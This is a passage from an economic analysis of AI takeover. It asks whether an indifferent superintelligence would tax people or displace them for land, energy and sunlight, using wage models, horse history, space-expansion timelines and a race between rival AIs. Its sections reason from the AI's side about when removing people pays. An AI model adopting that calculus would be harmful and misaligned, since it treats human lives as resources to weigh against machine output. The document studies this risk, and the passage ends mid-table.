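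Keeping the climate fit for people would restrict the AI far more than the energy people use would. If 10 billion people shared Freitas's limit of 1,000 terawatts, each would have 100 kilowatts, more than 40 times what people use now. At present levels of use, they would leave about 98 percent of the total to the AI. But the AI's machines might work well on a planet whose surface was at 100 °C, and it could then release 260,000 terawatts. By staying within Freitas's limit, it would give up more than 99 percent of the industry that Earth could hold. The energy it gave up would be less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

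An AI might get around some of this by shading the planet. Blocking 1 percent of the sunlight would offset 1,200 terawatts of waste heat, and would take a screen of at least 1.3 million square kilometers in space. Dimming the Sun that much would probably do much less harm to plants than the warming it prevented. Freitas dismissed giant sunscreens because they would devastate photosynthesis, and he is right if the AI wants to release as much heat as the Sun supplies, since it would have to block nearly all the light. He also considered removing the atmosphere's greenhouse gases, and calculated that an Earth with no atmosphere could release about 20,000 terawatts at its present average temperature. Removing the whole atmosphere would help an AI keep its machines cool, but people would have no air to breathe.

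## What people and machines earn from the same resources

An AI choosing between taxing people and displacing them would need to compare what it could collect from people for each unit of energy or land they use with what machines would earn from the same unit. Neither number is known for a superintelligence, but a rough comparison is possible now because people and machines already share electricity, land and chips, and both produce things that somebody pays for.

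### Dollars per kilowatt-hour and per hectare

World output is about $115 trillion a year. People use about 166 trillion kilowatt-hours of energy a year, an average of 19 terawatts, so they produce roughly 70 cents of output per kilowatt-hour.

The rent on a chip is a convenient measure of what machines earn. Nvidia's H100, common in AI data centers since 2023, has rented for around $2 an hour. It draws about 1.3 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so it earns about $1.50 per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a data center using 1 gigawatt all year would take in about $13 billion. These figures are approximate, and rents change quickly.

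Machines seem to earn twice as much as people per kilowatt-hour if you count only the electricity that data centers use. A power station that burns fuel uses about 2.5 units of energy to make one unit of electricity, so counting the fuel lowers the machines' figure to about 60 cents. The figure for people depends even more on what you count. It is over $16 per kilowatt-hour if you count only the energy in their food, and about a tenth of a cent if you include the sunlight on their farms.

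The comparison is clearer for land. A 1-gigawatt data center might cover 400 hectares, and the solar farms to power it would cover about 10,000 more if they delivered 10 watts per square meter of land. Farming brings in about $4.5 trillion a year from 4.8 billion hectares of crops and pasture. Nearly everything else people produce comes from the 100 million hectares of cities, towns and villages.

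| | Earnings |
|---|---|
| **Per kilowatt-hour** | |
| People, counting only food | $16 |
| Data center, counting electricity | $1.50 |
| People, counting their whole energy supply | $0.70 |
| Data center, counting fuel burned for electricity | $0.60 |
| People, counting sunlight on farmland | About $0.001 |
| **Per hectare per year** | |
| Data center alone | $33 million |
| Data center with its solar farms | $1.3 million |
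| Settlements | $1.1 million |
| Settlements and farmland together | $23,000 |
| Farmland | $900 |

Housing earns less per hectare than settlements as a whole. A suburb with 15 homes per hectare, each renting for $20,000 a year, brings in $300,000 per hectare a year. But people in cities need farms to feed them, so the fairest comparison is between a data center with its solar farms and settlements with their farmland. On that measure, the machines earn more than 50 times as much per hectare.

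An AI's earnings would fall below $1.3 million per hectare as it took more land. Solar farms on 1 percent of the world's farmland would supply about 4.8 terawatts, nearly 100 times what data centers use now. At $1.50 per kilowatt-hour, the computing would cost $63 trillion a year, more than half of the world's annual output. Nobody could pay that, so the price would fall long before anyone built that much. Meanwhile, the price of food would rise as farmland shrank.

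Much of the $2 an hour goes to pay for the chip, the server and the building, so the profit is smaller than the revenue. The revenue also comes from people, so an AI that displaced them would lose its customers. Computing would then be worth only what it added to the AI's own goals.

### Where AI companies outbid people

AI companies are already buying memory that would otherwise have gone into phones. According to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), AI orders and multiyear contracts now tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity. The article covers a December 2 forecast by the market research firm IDC, which expects the average smartphone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682, and shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027.

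Poorer buyers lose the most. Makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to ship about 180 million in 2027. According to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026), shipments in 2027 will fall by 20.1 percent in the Middle East and Africa but by only 3 percent in the United States. The average price is rising partly because cheap models are disappearing. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects worldwide shipments to fall by 6 percent in 2027, about half the decline IDC forecasts.

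Memory makers earn higher margins on memory for servers, so they sell to data centers first, and phone makers get less as a side effect. Forecasters underestimated how long the shortage would last. In February, The Straits Times' *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (2026) reported that IDC expected the phone market to grow by 2 percent in 2027. Some cloud companies have now secured supplies into 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026). New factories should start production in 2028, but IDC expects their memory to go to AI and servers first too.

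AI companies could also pay far more than most people for electricity and land. Someone who already owns an H100 gains by running it as long as power costs less than about $1.50 per kilowatt-hour, roughly nine times what an American household pays. A 1-gigawatt data center earns enough revenue in four hours to buy its 400 hectares at the usual price of American cropland. Grid rules, permits and slow construction limit how much electricity and land these companies can get.

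Rich buyers have outbid people for necessities before. In his 2024 Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith points out that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. He also cites the view that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s.

In all these cases, people are on both sides of the market and governments can step in. Neither would be true under an AI that nobody could overrule.

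### What happens to wages

Economists have modeled what people would earn once machines could do all their work, and these models can also be used to estimate how much a ruler could tax them. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that would be lost if that worker stopped. The most a ruler could take is therefore roughly the wage minus the cost of keeping the worker alive.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing each takes. Machines do the easy tasks first and move up the ranking. Wages rise at first, because machines make the economy more productive and people are still scarce in the tasks that remain. Later, so many people crowd into so few tasks that they are no longer scarce, and their wage falls to what a machine earns.

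Wages can fall suddenly. In one example with ten times as much machine capacity as labor, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 percent. By the time machines can do 91 percent of tasks, people earn no more than machines do, even though the other 9 percent still require a person.

If machines can never do some tasks, wages in the basic model can recover, or even grow forever, provided the economy builds machines fast enough. But when Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or sunlight, wages always fall eventually. In a simulation where this fixed resource earns 10 percent of all income, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour permanently stops being scarce after about 25 years.

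The reason is crowding. If machines and workers together multiply by *n* while land stays the same, and land earns a share *c* of income, the wage changes by a factor of

*n*^(−*c*).

With *c* at 10 percent, a thousandfold increase in machines would halve the wage. In the model, investors stop adding machines when the return no longer makes up for wear and their own impatience. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, 10 percent a year for wear and 4 percent for impatience, the wage settles at 0.14. If impatience were only 1 percent, investors would keep building for longer and the wage would fall to 0.11, about a fifth lower. People are therefore worse off here too when investors are more patient, even though nobody in the model removes them.

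Korinek and Suh find that if machines also take over research, technology can improve fast enough to raise wages again. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, agrees that this could last for many years, but not forever. Even 1 percent growth a year, sustained for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He argues that once progress slows, the shortage of land and energy will determine what people earn.

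Barnett compares this to life before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept wages near subsistence. When wages fell below that level, people starved, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. If machines can do all the work, starvation no longer raises wages. They can fall until they barely cover the energy a machine needs, which could be much less than a person needs. He guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

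His illustration is close to the displacement view. AIs multiply and bid up the price of land, because its owners can use it for computers. Food then costs more than a person can earn. In a market, *R* > *T* appears as a wage below subsistence, because the price of food includes what machines would have earned from the land that grew it.

In a market, people might live quite comfortably even if their wages collapsed. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect that full automation would probably make most people much better off despite the lost wages, since people also earn income from investments. Thompson's monopolist could tax those investments away, leaving people with only their work to offer.

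### What a person is worth in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages. He assumes that machines can do any job given enough computing power, and concludes that people would then earn the value of the computing power their work saves. If your job takes ten H100 chips, and each rents for $2 an hour, an employer would pay you up to $20 an hour. If one chip could do it, you would earn at most $2 an hour.

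This is a more exact version of Thompson's argument that people are worth keeping because they save an AI's time. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the chapter, Benzell and Fradkin also suggest that it may formalize the claim that an AI would keep people because its own time has other uses.

Restrepo separates work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Machines eventually take on all of this work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, does not have to expand, and some of it may stay entirely human. The work that stays human pays less than the computing power needed to copy it would cost, because otherwise machines would do it.

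He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A small group of workers who left to produce things the old way, without AI, would make as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the new economy, the world could produce more if they left, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least as much.

The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo says it fails if production also needs another scarce resource, because the group would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He adds that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people's combined income from wages and land would still rise because people own the land. The claim about income depends on property rights that an all-powerful AI could ignore.

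Restrepo expects people's share of total income to shrink to almost nothing. He cites an estimate that the world's computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. But an AI's decision about whether to keep people depends more on whether the resources each person uses could run enough machines to replace that person.

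### The break-even point

This calculation needs three numbers. Let *C* be the computing power it takes to do what a person does, *P* the power in watts that becomes available if the person is gone, and *h* the fraction of the year that people work. The efficiency machines must reach, in operations per second per watt, is

*C* × *h* ÷ *P*.

About 3.6 billion of the world's 8 billion people work, for perhaps 2,000 hours a year each. That averages 900 hours per person, or about a tenth of the year, counting children and the retired. Machines can run all the time, so *h* is about 0.1. For *C*, Restrepo gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for the brain, but elsewhere in the chapter he starts it at 10¹⁵. AI data centers now perform roughly 10¹² operations per second per watt, counting the power used by servers and cooling.

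*P* depends on what the AI takes. The food a person eats supplies about 100 watts, and all the energy a person uses comes to about 2,300 watts. Each person's share of the world's farmland is 0.6 hectares, which could supply about 60,000 watts if the AI covered it with solar farms like those in the earlier example. The table shows how much today's machines would have to improve to break even.

| Power freed per person | *C* = 10¹⁵ | *C* = 10¹⁶ | *C* = 10¹⁷ | *C* = 10¹⁸ |
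|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (100 W) | None | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| All energy use (2,300 W) | None | None | 4 times | 43 times |
| Solar farms on farmland (60,000 W) | None | None | None | 1.7 times |

If an AI could use people's farmland for power, today's chips would be efficient enough, or nearly so, across the whole range. If it could use only the energy in people's food, it might need chips a thousand times more efficient, which would take about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years.

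Such efficiency is physically possible, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. The 100 watts that keep a body alive could run five machines as efficient as the brain. Working without a break, they would do about as much as 50 people.

Computing power is not the same as useful work, however. An H100 rents for $2 an hour and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which matches the lowest estimate for the brain. The average worker produces about $16 an hour, though some of that comes from their equipment. Either a brain does much more than 10¹⁵ operations per second, or today's software uses each operation less effectively than a brain does. The table shows what chips would have to do if software were as good as a brain.

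If the AI collects only half of what people produce, every break-even figure in the table falls by half, because machines need to earn only half as much to match it. But machines also need new chips, repairs and, for physical work, robot bodies, and the cost of these raises the figures. Nobody knows which effect would be larger for machines that haven't been built yet.

### If chips are scarce

Smith's case for well-paid human work begins with the fact that AI needs computing power and people do not. The supply of computing power at any moment is finite, however large, so its owners will put it to its most valuable uses and leave other work to people.

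In his example, an AI is five times better than a human doctor but could earn twice as much doing electrical engineering, so the human sees the patient. He argues that making AI cheaper would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable things for it to do.

Chips are scarce for now. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10²² operations per second for the world's AI computing power in 2025. Even if a human brain performs only 10¹⁵ operations per second, that computing power would equal 10 million brains. Running continuously, it could match the working hours of about 44 million people, just over 1 percent of the human workforce.

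As long as chip factories limit computing power, an AI would gain little from people's energy and land, because it would have no chips to use them on. Smith's argument is thus a reason to expect a low *R* in the earlier model. He also points to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that turning energy into computing power will stay difficult.

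He therefore adds a caveat that if anyone can get more computing power just by using more energy, it could make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. In the reposted version, he says AI taking people's land and energy is a greater economic danger than AI taking their jobs, and he favors legal limits on data centers.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Steve Newman argued for displacement by asking Smith why a "planetary overlord who only cares about increasing material wealth" would spend anything on keeping people alive. He said such a ruler could reprogram a farm robot to clear land for a chip factory, turn fields into solar farms and use building materials for robots. He accepted that computing power is limited at any moment, but thought the ruler would invest in raising the limit.

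Smith replied that this resembled a classroom example in which one person owns everything and the rest starve. He said technology would determine whether investment removed the limit. The two agreed on three ways to avoid the problem: a natural limit on making more AI, a legal limit on the energy that data centers use, or a way of sharing the wealth, such as public ownership of natural resources. Smith added that people would also be safe if they kept some skills that AI lacked.

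Two of the three need a government that can tell AI companies, or the AI itself, what to do. Under Thompson's monopolist, people would be left with the natural limit and whatever skills AI lacked. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chipmaking equipment to be a bottleneck in the short term, but point out that the economy can produce more of both. The memory shortage fits this so far, since manufacturers have responded by building factories.

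Newman had earlier raised another difficulty in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. Most jobs use up something valuable besides the worker's time, and a person may waste it. You would not give a patient to a human surgeon, or a delivery van to a human driver, if a machine would do much better with either. Explaining a job to a person may also take longer than an AI would need to do it. A reader replied that people could still be worth hiring because AI would be too expensive to spare. That reply does not answer the point about explaining if the AI must spend its own time on the explanation.

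### Why horses lost their jobs

Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines replaced altogether, but they had survived earlier inventions. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, some people expected canals to put horses out of work because a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo in a canal boat as in a cart, but people shipped far more goods once shipping was cheaper. Railways later replaced most long-distance coaches, but people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

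The internal combustion engine took over much of the work that horses did. Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who says the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. Clark argues that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept working, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed." By 1960, the horse population in the United States had fallen 85 percent from its peak.

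*Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows why comparative advantage did not keep horses employed. Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at plowing, and each acre it plows frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. Keeping the horse is worthwhile only if that extra freight earns more than the horse's upkeep costs.

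*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) found that feeding horses and mules in the United States took about 93 million acres of cropland at the peak in 1915. Between 1880 and 1920, these animals ate the output of more than a quarter of harvested cropland. Access' *Horse Power* (2007) cites a British farmer who calculated that each horse ate the produce of five acres, enough to feed six to eight people.

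As tractors replaced horses, the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Cheaper feed slowed the decline in horses but did not stop it, because stables, veterinary care and the farmer's time still cost money. Smith thinks urban land and human effort were the scarce resources that mattered most. Cheaper food might likewise fail to save human workers if machines competed with them for the land they live on.

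Many farmers kept their old horses after buying tractors, partly out of affection, even when the animals' work was worth less than their upkeep. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 6 percent. An AI that cared nothing for people would not put off displacing them out of affection.

### Are people different?

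In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons to think that people will do better than horses did. First, engines replaced horses so completely because they were better at everything by about the same margin, whereas AI's advantage over people varies by task. AI might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists, and when abilities differ like this, adding more AI raises the amount each person can produce. Even people with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes.

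Second, people can use new technology and equipment, which horses could not. A farmer today earns a good living even though food is cheap, because a tractor lets one person grow so much of it. Third, people will own the AIs and will spend much of their new wealth on things that other people make.

Tabarrok's third reason does not apply to a ruler that owns itself and everything else. The other two do, because a selfish AI would also gain a higher *T* from giving people the jobs they did best and the tools to do them well. But a person with better tools uses more resources, and the AI could give the same resources to a machine. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* includes an author's reply with a simple model of this choice. In that model, if technology that helps people improves by 1 or 2 percent a year while full automation improves by 10 percent or more, investors eventually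 stop equipping people, whose work becomes obsolete.

Tabarrok says his argument is not a mathematical deduction. He would worry if AI's intelligence stalled while robots advanced quickly, because machines would then be closer to perfect substitutes for people without bringing much new technology or wealth. He considers this possible but unlikely. He acknowledges that producing more does not guarantee a higher wage, because AI might make whatever people produce so abundant that its price falls faster than their output rises.

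### What only people can sell

Some jobs survive because customers specifically want a person or a horse to do them. The horses that still work mostly run races or give pony rides. Korinek and Suh call the human equivalents nostalgic jobs, and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, wages can keep rising even after machines can do everything, if society keeps enough of these jobs for people. Athletes might be safe for the same reason, and Tabarrok expects a market for handmade luxuries. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* says that before factories, people knew the weaver who made their shirts and the baker who made their bread, and that this relationship was part of what they were buying.

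Like professional chess, all of these jobs depend on human customers, so an indifferent AI would gain nothing by taking a share of what they produce. Suppose 90 people in a village of 100 cut one another's hair, teach and tell stories, while the other 10 mine copper. The 90 may be very well paid, but the AI can use only the copper. It could send the 90 to work in the mine, but they would again be competing with machines there.

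An indifferent AI could collect less than the 70 cents of output that people produce per kilowatt-hour, because much of that output consists of services that only other people want.

Physical work is a better prospect for people. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground or picking up a cup, often take far more computing than things they find hard, such as arithmetic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if essential physical jobs take enough computing power to automate, people could keep doing them for a long time, and indefinitely if the supply of computing power stops growing. An AI indifferent to people would have more use for an electrician than for a priest, at least until it had robots that could wire its data centers for less than it costs to keep the electrician.

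## How delay and expansion beyond Earth change the comparison

The comparison of earnings per hectare assumed that machines could be placed only on Earth. The Sun gives off more than 2 billion times as much light as reaches Earth, and an AI that could use the rest would have less reason to want farmland. How much this helps people depends on what power from space costs and whether the AI can get that power before it runs out of room on Earth.

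### What a field is worth when the AI can go elsewhere

A data center with its solar farms earns about $1.3 million per hectare a year, but that figure includes everything the chips earn, not just what the land contributes. If the AI could run the same chips on power from another source, losing a hectare of solar farm would cost it only the difference in the price of power. A hectare supplies about 880 megawatt-hours a year, so it is worth about $880 a year to the AI if the next best source costs $1 more per megawatt-hour, and about $8,800 if that source costs $10 more.

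People produce about $23,000 a year per hectare of settlements and farmland. An AI that taxed half of that would collect $11,500, so it would gain by replacing them with solar farms only if power from elsewhere cost at least $13 more per megawatt-hour than power from those farms.

On Earth, the next best source might be a desert or a stretch of ocean, and the difference could stay small until the AI had filled those or its waste heat became the limit. In space, the difference depends mostly on launch costs. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in an orbit with nearly constant sunlight collects three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Power from such panels would cost as much as off-grid power on the ground if launches cost about $250 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 now.

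A whole data center in orbit needs even cheaper launches, partly because nobody can replace its failed chips. Forethought assumes that the data center would lose about 9 percent of its computing power a year. The last column below is the extra cost of going to orbit divided by the 10,000 hectares of solar farm that a 1-gigawatt data center needs on the ground.

| Where the data center is | Cost of 1 gigawatt for five years | Value of a hectare of solar farm, per year |
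|---|---|---|
| On the ground, off-grid | $42.5 billion | – |
| In orbit, at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $114,000 |
| In orbit, at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | Nothing |

If launch costs were $250 per kilogram, the field would be worth about ten times what the AI could collect in tax from the people living on it. At $100 per kilogram, and assuming lighter servers, the AI would do better to build in orbit and would have no use for the field as a power site. So a fairly modest fall in launch costs could take farmland from well above the break-even point to well below it.

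Soares's argument that an AI could harvest both the Sun and Earth holds for an AI with machines to spare. But an AI that is still short of solar panels will put each one where it yields the most, so it won't cover farmland until it has filled the better sites.

### How soon space could take the pressure off

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all its work. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots replaced the workers, and factories put everything they made into building more factories, output would double about once a year with 2017 production methods. Growth would start more slowly, because robots and the tools to make them are scarce today. Electricity supply would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

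If total energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, it would pass Freitas's climate limit of 1,000 terawatts after about ten years. Growth could be faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates doubling times of four to eight months when production methods are adapted to fast growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* considers only the energy supply and finds that thin solar panels built to last only a year, along with their storage and power lines, could double in ten days to a month.

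Launching computers from Earth would not relieve much of this pressure. SemiAnalysis' *To Boldly Go* quotes a May 2026 filing in which SpaceX says it aims to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At that rate, it would take 190 years to put as much power in orbit as people use now. Industry in space would have to grow by building more of itself from material already there.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how this might go on Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface. They throw rock into space, where other machines turn it into mirrors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to the mine. Even if turning each load of rock into working mirrors takes five years, the machines dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

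The mirrors would be useful long before the swarm was finished. The first panels would supply about 3 gigawatts, and the finished swarm would supply a third of the Sun's output. If power grew by a constant percentage each year, it would pass 1,000 terawatts after about 10 years. After about 15 years, it would pass 260,000 terawatts, the most that industry on a boiling Earth could release.

So an AI that began on Mercury and on Earth at the same time could have plenty of power in space by the time Earth's climate reached its limit. This timing could easily slip, because the AI would first have to land self-copying factories on Mercury, and nobody has built such factories even on Earth. If that took ten years, Earth would be the AI's main source of power for most of the following decade.

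People would be most useful to the superintelligence early on. *The Industrial Explosion*, a forum post that also predicts that robot factories will copy themselves about once a year, describes an earlier stage in which AIs direct human workers and raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Binder likewise thinks factories might hire more people during the boom. The pressure on people would be greatest after robots had replaced them and before the AI could expand into space.

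Once the AI had used up the rest of the Sun's output, the sunlight that falls on Earth would be worth taking again, because the next best source would be another star, more than four light-years away. The Sun's output is about 380 billion times 1,000 terawatts, so an AI that started at 1,000 terawatts would need between 38 and 39 doublings to use it all. That would take about four decades if its energy use doubled every year, and about 13 years if it doubled every four months.

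| Period | Next best source of power | Value of Earth's land and sunlight | Value of people's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots are scarce | Elsewhere on Earth | High | High |
| Robots are plentiful, but space is hard to reach | Elsewhere on Earth | High | Falling |
| Space has room | An empty orbit | Low | Low |
| The AI uses all the sunlight | Another star | High | Low |

A temporary shortage might not be enough reason to remove people. In the earlier example, an AI gave up 50 units to clear people away and then earned 2 extra units per period. If the shortage lasted only 20 periods, the AI would get back at most 40 of the 50. It would lose more after the shortage if the people it had removed would have paid more in tax than it earned from their land. But once the AI had filled the solar system, the gain from clearing them would be permanent.

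### What a month of delay costs

Keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He added that people who expect AI to advance extremely fast should think in hours or days. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

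The delay depends on how much slower growth is in space. An AI that stopped at 1,000 terawatts on Earth, instead of going on to 260,000, would need about eight doublings in space to catch up. If each doubling took 13 months in space and 12 on Earth, the AI would fall eight months behind. The delay would be as short as a month only if space added less than four days to each year-long doubling. If industry doubled every two weeks, growth in space could be a quarter slower and the AI would lose only about a month. So a month is a reasonable guess for very fast growth, but it may be too low if industry doubles once a year.

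For an AI that cares only about the total it will eventually control, the loss is tiny either way. The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of even light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that about three drop out each year. By volume, the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. An AI that delayed by a month would therefore lose one part in 60 billion, or about a quarter of a galaxy, and even a five-year delay would lose it only a billionth.

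Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at 80 percent of the speed of light could reach 760 million bright galaxies, while probes at 99 percent could reach 4.1 billion. An AI that could raise its probes' speed from 80 to 99 percent by waiting a million years should wait, since it would lose only about 0.02 percent of the galaxies. It might well be waiting for better probes anyway, in which case sparing people would not delay it.

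It also wouldn't need Earth's sunlight for the expansion itself. In Armstrong and Sandberg's most demanding design, launching two probes toward every galaxy within range takes about six hours of the Sun's output. Adding the light that falls on Earth would shorten that time by about 10 microseconds.

The calculation is very different for an AI that discounts the future, because a month's delay postpones everything it will ever have. At a discount rate of 30 percent a year (a yearly discount factor of about 0.77), a gain next month is worth about 98 percent of the same gain now.

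| Delay | Loss to an AI that counts only the long-run total | Loss at 1 percent a year | Loss at 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 0.003% | 0.07% |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.08% | 2% |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 1% | 23% |
| Ten years | 1 in 500 million | 9% | 93% |

Greenblatt says that a very small motive to spare people would not be enough if a month's delay made an AI lose much more than one part in a million of the value it expects. The loss exceeds one part in a million if the AI discounts the future by more than about 0.001 percent a year, a rate few people would call impatient. He adds that most kinds of impatient AI would be less likely to seize power and more willing to make deals with people. That lowers the risk of a takeover by an impatient AI, but it doesn't help people once such an AI has taken over.

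### Patience and permanent reservations

Unlike a delay, letting people keep their land for good costs the AI some income every year. The table shows the value of a field that would earn the AI 1 unit a year forever, calculated with the same sum as a ruler's yearly tax.

| Discount rate per year | Share of its future the AI loses by a month's delay | Present value of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 4.3 units |
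| 1% | 0.08% | 101 units |
| 0.01% | 0.0008% | 10,001 units |

As the AI becomes more patient, the delay takes away a smaller share of its future, while the field becomes more valuable in absolute terms. If the AI could take the field by spending 50 units once, it would do so at 1 percent but not at 30 percent. A very patient AI might therefore wait a month, or even several years, to avoid killing anyone, but still refuse to leave people a whole planet indefinitely.

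If the AI is more patient, the field is still no larger a share of its total wealth, so an AI that judges losses as a share of its wealth could still be willing to leave the field to people.

### When a few days decide who gets what

All of this assumes that one AI can set its own pace. In the war between AIs that Christiano fears most, none of them could, because one that moved a couple of days faster than the others could end up with a much larger share. If they all moved that much faster, they would gain almost nothing as a group.

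Suppose two equally strong AIs are expanding and will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to the size of their industries. Sparing Earth would delay each by a month. If only one waits, the other keeps growing, and its lead depends on how fast industry doubles.

| Doubling time | Size of the AI that went ahead, relative to the one that waited | Share left for the AI that waited |
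|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 48.6% |
| 6 months | 1.12 times | 47.1% |
| 1 month | 2 times | 33.3% |
| 10 days | 8 times | 11% |

Even with the slowest growth, the AI that waits loses 1.4 percent of the universe to its rival. That is more than 800 million times what the two would lose together if both waited. Binder makes a similar point about countries. When output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival.

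With a doubling time of one month, the two AIs face these choices. The first number in each pair is A's share.

| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50%, 50% | 33%, 67% |
| **A goes ahead** | 67%, 33% | 50%, 50% |

Suppose each AI cares enough about people to give up a millionth of the universe to save them. If B waits, A can gain 17 percent of the universe by going ahead, far more than it would give up to save people. If B goes ahead, B will wreck Earth whatever A does, so A would lose 17 percent by waiting and save nobody. So both go ahead and people die, and each AI gets half the universe, just as it would have if both had waited.

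This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more players make it worse, because a single AI that goes ahead is enough to ruin Earth. If ten AIs each had a 95 percent chance of holding back, there would be only about a 60 percent chance that all ten did. In Thompson's model, rivalry protects people because they can flee to whichever AI robs them least. But an AI racing its rivals gains little from attracting human workers if its robots double in number every few months, and fleeing to another AI would not protect people from damage to the climate.

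Soares replied to Christiano that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If so, the race between AIs would end sooner, and the winner could then spare people by giving up one part in 60 billion of its resources for each month of delay. But each day of delay would matter even more during the race, because the AI that fell behind would lose everything.

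A head start matters less once the AIs are launching probes. A probe moving at 99 percent of the speed of light would overtake one that had left a month earlier at 98 percent after about eight years. Since a journey to a distant galaxy takes millions of years, an AI with slightly faster probes could launch later and still arrive first. But if both AIs had equally fast probes, the one that launched first would arrive first everywhere.

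An agreement that bound both AIs to wait could solve the problem. Each would lose only half of one part in 60 billion, and each would save something it valued about 120,000 times as much. The agreement would work even if only one of them cared about people, because that AI could give the other about an eighth of a galaxy to make up for its lost month.

The agreement need not mention Earth. If two AIs agreed in advance that each would get half of the universe whatever the size of its industry, neither would gain by hurrying, and either could slow down for any reason. They would have good reason to make such a deal, since it would also let them avoid a war.

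They would still have to make sure nobody cheated. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization that fears that others will grab the universe minimizes its risk by grabbing it first, because one side's defensive measure looks like an attack to the other. They also note that a group that left fast enough could get too far ahead to ever be caught. An AI that controlled most of the Sun's output could launch its probes in hours, so its rival would have to spot the preparations or be able to punish whatever part of the AI stayed behind.

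## Keeping fewer people, or keeping them on less

Thompson treats humanity as a single tax base, and in the model with clearing added, the AI can only keep everyone or remove everyone. An AI powerful enough to do that could also keep only the people who paid the most tax, or move everyone onto a small part of the land.

### The next person

Suppose the AI decides about people one at a time. Each person it keeps pays some tax and uses some resources that machines could have used. A revenue-maximizer keeps people up to the point where the next person's taxable output equals the repurposing value of what that person uses. If *T*(*n*) is the tax it collects per period from *n* people, and *u* is what machines would earn from one person's resources, it stops where

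*T*(*n* + 1) − *T*(*n*) = *u*.

The extra tax falls as *n* rises. A few people may do work that machines still do badly, but once the AI has enough of them, the next person has to do something less valuable.

The examples in this section are original to this report. A hundred people each use one plot. As in the earlier model, they pay an average of 10 units in tax per period, and machines would earn 12 from each plot. Here, though, some people pay far more than others.

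| People | Tax from each | If each uses a whole plot (worth 12) | If each uses a quarter of a plot (worth 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 40 | Keep | Keep |
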